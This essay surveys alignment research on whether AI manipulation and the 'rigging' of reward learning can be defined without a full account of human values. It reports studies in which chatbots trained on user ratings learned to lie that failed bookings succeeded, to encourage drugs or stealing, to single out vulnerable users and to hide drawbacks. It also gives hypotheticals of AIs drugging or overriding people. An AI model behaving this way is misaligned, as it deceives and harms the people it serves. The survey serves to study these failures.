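Koen Holtman, who works on mathematical models of AI safety, raised a more basic objection in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. Suppose an AI's reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives that function a probability of 1 whatever happens. The AI can't influence what it learns, because it learns nothing, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. Holtman would still like an AI to be unable to influence what it learns, but he thinks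 this line of mathematics is probably a dead end without further constraints. He suggests modelling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, and cites his own *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) for such models.

The objection is correct, and it doesn't contradict any of the theorems. Armstrong himself had noted that a process is uninfluenceable if it never learns, or if it finds out what an adult wants and then does the opposite. The definitions protect the learning process from the agent, but once the agent has learned its goal, it may still have reason to change the person.

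Shah traces rigging to designers training an AI to score well while leaving its rule for interpreting evidence fixed. The AI then gains by creating evidence that the rule misinterprets. In his example, a robot infers that Alice likes whichever fruit she eats, and it finds apples easier to grasp than bananas. So it throws away the bananas, watches her eat an apple and infers that she likes apples. He recommends an assistance game, in which the AI and the person share a reward function that only the person knows. The AI maximises the reward it expects under its initial prior, so it gains nothing by creating misleading evidence.

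Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a good prior isn't enough if the AI interprets people badly. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would accept it after taking some. An AI that assumes people know what they want needs a reward function that explains both answers. One candidate makes heroin bad for her if the AI asks first, and good for her if the AI forces it on her before asking. An AI that adopts this function will force heroin on her without having deceived itself. Shah agreed that this was a serious problem but didn't count it as rigging. He and Armstrong also agreed that an AI can't rig what it learns about something it truly can't influence.

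### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models can learn to influence the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small chatbot model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with good ratings and away from replies with bad ones, then used the new version for the next round.

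Some simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to provide it. When a flight booking failed, it learned to tell the customer that the booking had succeeded. Other users were undecided about a harmful step, such as starting to smoke. They gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead and enjoyed it, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks when advising them.

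Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations reward harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. The researchers also used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

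These results only partly match the formal definition of rigging. A riggable agent influences which of several reward functions it ends up with, but this chatbot's reward was always the user's rating. That makes it closer to Holtman's smiles, where the AI has a fixed goal and gains by changing the person. The definition fits better if the ratings are treated as evidence of what users want, because the chatbot's replies then shift the evidence. The smoking conversations come closest to the definition, since the chatbot changed what users did and so how they rated it. But the training rewarded good ratings within conversations of one or two turns, and gave the chatbot no credit for making later rounds easier.

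Evidence from real users is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies would receive a heart, then trained a chatbot on its predictions. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on these predictions received 28% more hearts. Too much of this training also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart as a conversation ends. The chatbot exploited a flaw in the reward model but didn't rig the learning process, because the reward model was already complete and the chatbot's replies couldn't change it.

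*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes a similar bias towards flattering goodbyes. The developers also found that users often don't bother to give clarifying questions a thumbs-up, so a reward model trained on thumbs-ups favours a long answer over asking what the user meant. They now use such models only to help rank candidate replies, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

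## Does defining manipulation require an account of human values?

An AI that learns its goal properly may still have reason to change the person it learns from. Designers could try to prevent this by forbidding the AI to manipulate anyone, as corrigibility requires. In his 2019 post, Armstrong doubts that they can write such a rule without first working out what people value. A rule that didn't depend on those values would be better, because it would still hold if the AI got them wrong.

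### Explaining and manipulating

Armstrong starts from the observation that almost any AI has reason to influence people, so designers can't assume the motive will be absent. An AI that needs somebody to do something will try to influence what that person does, and one whose goal includes people's states of mind will try to influence those directly. A friendly AI's goal would include them, since it would at least want people to be happy rather than miserable.

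He then argues that honest explanation uses the same methods as manipulation. Suppose a well-meaning AI wants to explain the risk of diabetes to the woman who took the cake. It knows far more medicine than she does, so it has to simplify, leave out some arguably relevant details, stress what helps her understand and play down what would confuse her. An AI that wanted to sell her a diet plan would do the same. Requiring both AIs to tell the truth wouldn't distinguish them, because an AI can mislead her by choosing which true things to mention. Even if it mentions everything, it can steer her by choosing the order.

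The order of questions can greatly change people's answers. In an earlier post, *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong cites a 1950 survey of Americans. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers reversed the order, 90% agreed about the American journalists and 73% about the communist ones. Neither order involves a lie, and an interviewer has to ask one of the questions first.

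Armstrong can distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence only by whether the person ends up with a better understanding. But understanding is hard to measure, and an AI rewarded for producing it has a reason to aim for a particular state of mind in the person, as a manipulator does. A commenter objected that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination, and that people have to use part of their own values to judge whether it is.

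Armstrong writes that manipulation "might not be possible to specify" in a way that usefully separates it from values. Designers could still ban some extreme practices, especially for an AI of limited ability. An AI whose values are close to people's would also have less need to manipulate them. Armstrong thinks these two measures, perhaps with some physical constraints, might produce an AI that is very unlikely to manipulate people much.

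The researcher whose question prompted the post replied that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions fail. He thought it plausible that a good definition exists, but also plausible that there is none or that any good definition is too complex to grasp. He is right about what Armstrong showed, since the post rejects a few candidate definitions and gives no argument that covers the rest.

But the same researcher gave an example that makes the task look harder. Suppose a gambler believes that the left-hand slot machine pays 1 on average and the right-hand one pays 2, when they actually pay 1/2 and 2/3. Someone shows her a long run of honest results from the right-hand machine. She correctly learns that it pays about 2/3, so she switches to the left-hand machine, which she still believes pays 1. She now understands the machines better but earns less. If the person who showed her the results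 intended this, the researcher would call it manipulation. Improving someone's understanding therefore does not rule out manipulation, and only someone who knows that the gambler wants money can tell that the lesson harmed her.

Another commenter suggested defining good explanation and forbidding everything else. The AI might, for instance, share whichever facts the listener would find most interesting or surprising. Armstrong thought explanation could probably be defined, but wasn't confident that "explanation with no manipulation" could. Other readers pointed out that nobody can learn everything, so some goal or value has to guide which truths a person learns.

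Armstrong has also tried a test for manipulation that doesn't refer to what people value. An AI told to satisfy human preferences gains by giving people preferences that are easy to satisfy. Which ones are easiest depends on arbitrary details of its goal, such as how it scales different rewards. So if small changes to the AI's goal would leave people with different values, the AI is probably manipulating them. He then found that the test would miss an AI that turns people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, since the AI might do this under a wide range of goals.

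### Overriding as regret

Armstrong and Mindermann offer a definition in an appendix to their paper. They wanted it to distinguish informative advertisements from manipulative ones, and to cover extreme cases such as drug injections and coercive brain surgery. On their definition, an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by that function.

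Applying this requires first knowing the reward function, which behaviour alone can't reveal. In their model, the AI either leaves a rational person alone or makes her behave as if she had a different goal. An observer needs a normative assumption to decide whether the AI has taken over her behaviour, which would be an override, or whether her reward function always favoured the new goal in situations where the AI intervenes.

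The definition also has no neutral default, because it compares the AI's action with the best one available. Suppose the woman with the cake wants to be healthy. An AI that could make her perfectly rational but leaves her as she is counts as overriding her, while an AI that forcibly operates on her brain so that she always takes the fruit does not. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they haven't yet captured "mental integrity" or "self-determination". So even a complete account of what she wants to eat would not be enough, because she may want most to decide for herself, and the definition leaves that out.

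They also show why an AI that is trying to serve people might override them. Let R be the person's true reward function and R′ a substitute that is easy to satisfy, and let π′ be the behaviour that best serves R′. The AI thinks there is a small probability ε that R′ is what she really wants once it has intervened. If she is rational, overriding her pays when

ε V\*(R′) + (1 − ε) V(π′, R) > V\*(R).

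Suppose she earns 10 by her true reward function if the AI leaves her alone. The substitute is worth 100, the behaviour that serves it still earns 9.5 by her true reward function, and ε is 0.01. Overriding her then has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.405, which is more than 10, so the AI overrides her.

Her regret in this example is only 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann don't say how high regret must be, so an AI might take complete control of her behaviour without meeting their definition. The AI can also have an incentive to override her when her regret is high. If the substitute were worth 1,000, overriding her would yield 10.99 even if her new behaviour earned only 1 by her true reward function. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an enormous reward makes it worth believing in God even if God's existence is improbable. If the person isn't fully rational,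 the AI can gain without a substitute by making her pursue her own goals perfectly.

### When values change

Measuring regret also requires a stable reward function, and the Americans in the 1950 survey don't seem to have had one. Armstrong calls their values underdetermined and thinks it is a mistake to ask which of their answers was the real one. If circumstances determine what people come to value, a sufficiently powerful AI can change their values by changing the circumstances. Somebody therefore has to decide which influences count, and that decision also depends on values. Armstrong gives the example of whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals what they truly value. He answers, "do you want it to?", a question people will probably settle when sober.

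Carroll, Foote and colleagues model this formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A person's state of mind θ determines the reward function R_θ by which he judges events, and the AI's actions can change θ. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores every later one at 100. An AI that maximises the total of the scores he gives at the time will accept the initial loss, since three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Judging everything by Bob's initial reward function would prevent this. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies at the start, the AI would keep showing him the theories.

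Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's reward functions should count. Every rule either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the AI can only do nothing. They also observe that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems welcome. For example, the AI might persuade Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and then comes to love. The numbers could be the same for the piano and the conspiracies, so a definition based only on how his scores change would have to treat them alike.

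This is a better argument for Armstrong's conclusion than any in his post, although Carroll and colleagues claim only that the right standard may "sometimes" be impossible to identify from the formal structure. It also has a gap, because the example treats "influence" as a single action and doesn't describe how the AI does it. If the AI lied to Bob about the conspiracies but was honest about the piano, a definition could use that difference.

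### Definitions based on method

Many philosophers define manipulation by its method, so they would reject Armstrong's claim that only the resulting understanding separates manipulation from explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most of their accounts under bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

If manipulation is defined as influence that bypasses reason completely, an observer could identify it without knowing what is good for anyone. Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would be an example. But this definition would miss guilt trips and exaggeration, which work through a person's deliberation. Daniel Susser and colleagues propose a broader definition, that manipulation is influence the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This also needs little or no account of values,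 but it misses nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice. It would also cover too much with a very capable AI, since few listeners could tell how the order in which it presented information was affecting them, even when it was trying to help.

Trickery accounts hold that a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential view but argues that it fails. A belief is faulty if it is false, which is a matter of fact. It is harder to judge without values whether an emotion suits the situation, or whether attention dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Whether the diabetes warning frightens the woman too much depends on how much her health matters compared with the cake. Some versions judge faultiness by the manipulator's own standards instead, but then an AI that sincerely considered terror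 appropriate could terrify her without manipulating her.

Pressure accounts cover nagging and emotional blackmail, which make refusing unpleasant. Robert Noggle combines pressure with trickery by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. In his view, someone who gives in to manipulative pressure acts against her own better judgement. To recognise that mistake, an observer has to know her better judgement, which again raises the question of what she wants.

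Michael Klenk's account answers Armstrong more directly. He defines a manipulator as someone who doesn't care whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the target. Two speakers could then give the woman the same warning in the same words, and only the one who chose them without caring whether they revealed reasons to her would be manipulating her. The encyclopedia makes a related point about unavoidable influence. Passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, every explanation has to have some order, but the choice of a particular order can still be manipulative.

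Klenk's account shows that Armstrong dismissed definitions based on method too quickly. But to apply it, designers would need to know why an AI chose its words and what counts as a reason for the person it is addressing. The encyclopedia raises this difficulty for similar accounts, because reasons can be moral or prudential, and objective or subjective. Designers can define lies and subliminal messages with little reference to values, but to cover more cases they need more judgements about what is relevant or appropriate. Those judgements still fall well short of a complete account of human values.

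Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition will cover every case, because manipulation shades into other kinds of influence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a law against the worst forms. Armstrong similarly suggests banning extreme practices.

### Proposals for AI systems

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed comparing what people value after an AI acts with what they would have valued if it had done nothing. His tentative formula scores a policy π as

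empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

Empowerment is how much the AI increases people's power to get what they want through their own actions. The other factor measures how similar people's probable values V are under the AI's policy and under π₀, the policy of doing nothing. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for no change. Suppose an AI that does someone's chores has an empowerment of 10 and a similarity of 1, so it scores 10. If it also discusses philosophy with her, it might raise her empowerment to 12 but reduce the similarity to 0.8. Its score would fall to 12 × 0.8 = 9.6, so it would avoid the discussion.

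Harms acknowledges that his formula discourages even benign teaching, and calls the formula a stopgap. It also discourages the AI from protecting people against manipulation by others, if the protection changes what they would otherwise have come to value. Steven Byrnes objected in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only what people want for its own sake. The AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plans, but could not tell him intense stories about the suffering of pigs to make him care more about pigs. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem. But to follow Harms's rule, the AI has to know which of a person's wants are ends and which are only means.

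Byrnes also considers using idealised reflection as the baseline. An AI would be giving counsel if it moved a person towards what she would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulating her if it moved her away. This definition would allow an AI to teach. Byrnes asks whether such reflection has a definite result, and whether people would be happy with it. He also wonders whether this is really a definition of manipulation or a way of learning people's values. It seems to be the latter, since an AI that knew what a person would conclude after ideal reflection would already have an account of her values.

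An AI could instead give people relevant information without caring what they conclude or trying to produce any particular desire. This proposal depends least on an account of values, and Byrnes thinks it fits common sense well. He rejects it because he wants advanced AI to explain important and unintuitive discoveries, and doubts it can do so without caring whether people understand. What people believe also affects what they want. One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully without aiming for any particular conclusion. That would rule out the slot-machine trick if full understanding includes both machines, but designers would still have to decide which evidence matters.

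Designers might also let people judge for themselves which interactions are manipulative. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) points out a difficulty with relying on what people say or show they accept. Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but object to brainwashing. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to brainwash someone in such a conversation. People approve of these conversations partly because nobody they have met could brainwash them this way.

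### Is there a natural idea of manipulation?

Byrnes reaches a conclusion like Armstrong's for a different reason. He thinks the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's will causes her actions but has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will. But Bob's desires have causes too. Byrnes expects an AI that can predict people very well to find less and less use for the distinction between what they choose and what their surroundings make them do.

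He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating anyone could therefore manipulate people and regard this as helpful advice. Byrnes's current guess is that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful for making AI safe.

One commenter replied that deception, at least, can be described without mentioning free will. In the commenter's description, one party says something false or incomplete, which predictably leads the other to act on mistaken beliefs and serve the first party's preferences. Byrnes agreed that particular examples needn't mention free will. The reply weakens Byrnes's argument more than Armstrong's, because the description still refers to what both parties want.

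John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks a natural definition probably exists. He argues that a general intelligence solves hard problems by splitting them into smaller ones and giving each to a different part of itself. A part working on one task could do better at it by taking over parts working on others. If this happened constantly, the mind couldn't solve complicated problems. Any capable mind built this way must therefore have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same one. He admits that the argument doesn't show what that method is.

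Byrnes doubts that human minds are divided so sharply. He gives the example of someone who needs to dry a wool sweater before going out. She won't put it in a very hot dryer, because she still has in mind that she wants to look nice. Wentworth answered that people often lose sight of a larger goal while working on a smaller one. Byrnes replied that they usually notice this later and learn from it.

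Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his argument may not extend to an AI and a person. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, and one part has interfered with another if the whole mind achieves that goal less well. An AI and a person have no such common standard unless the AI already shares the person's values.
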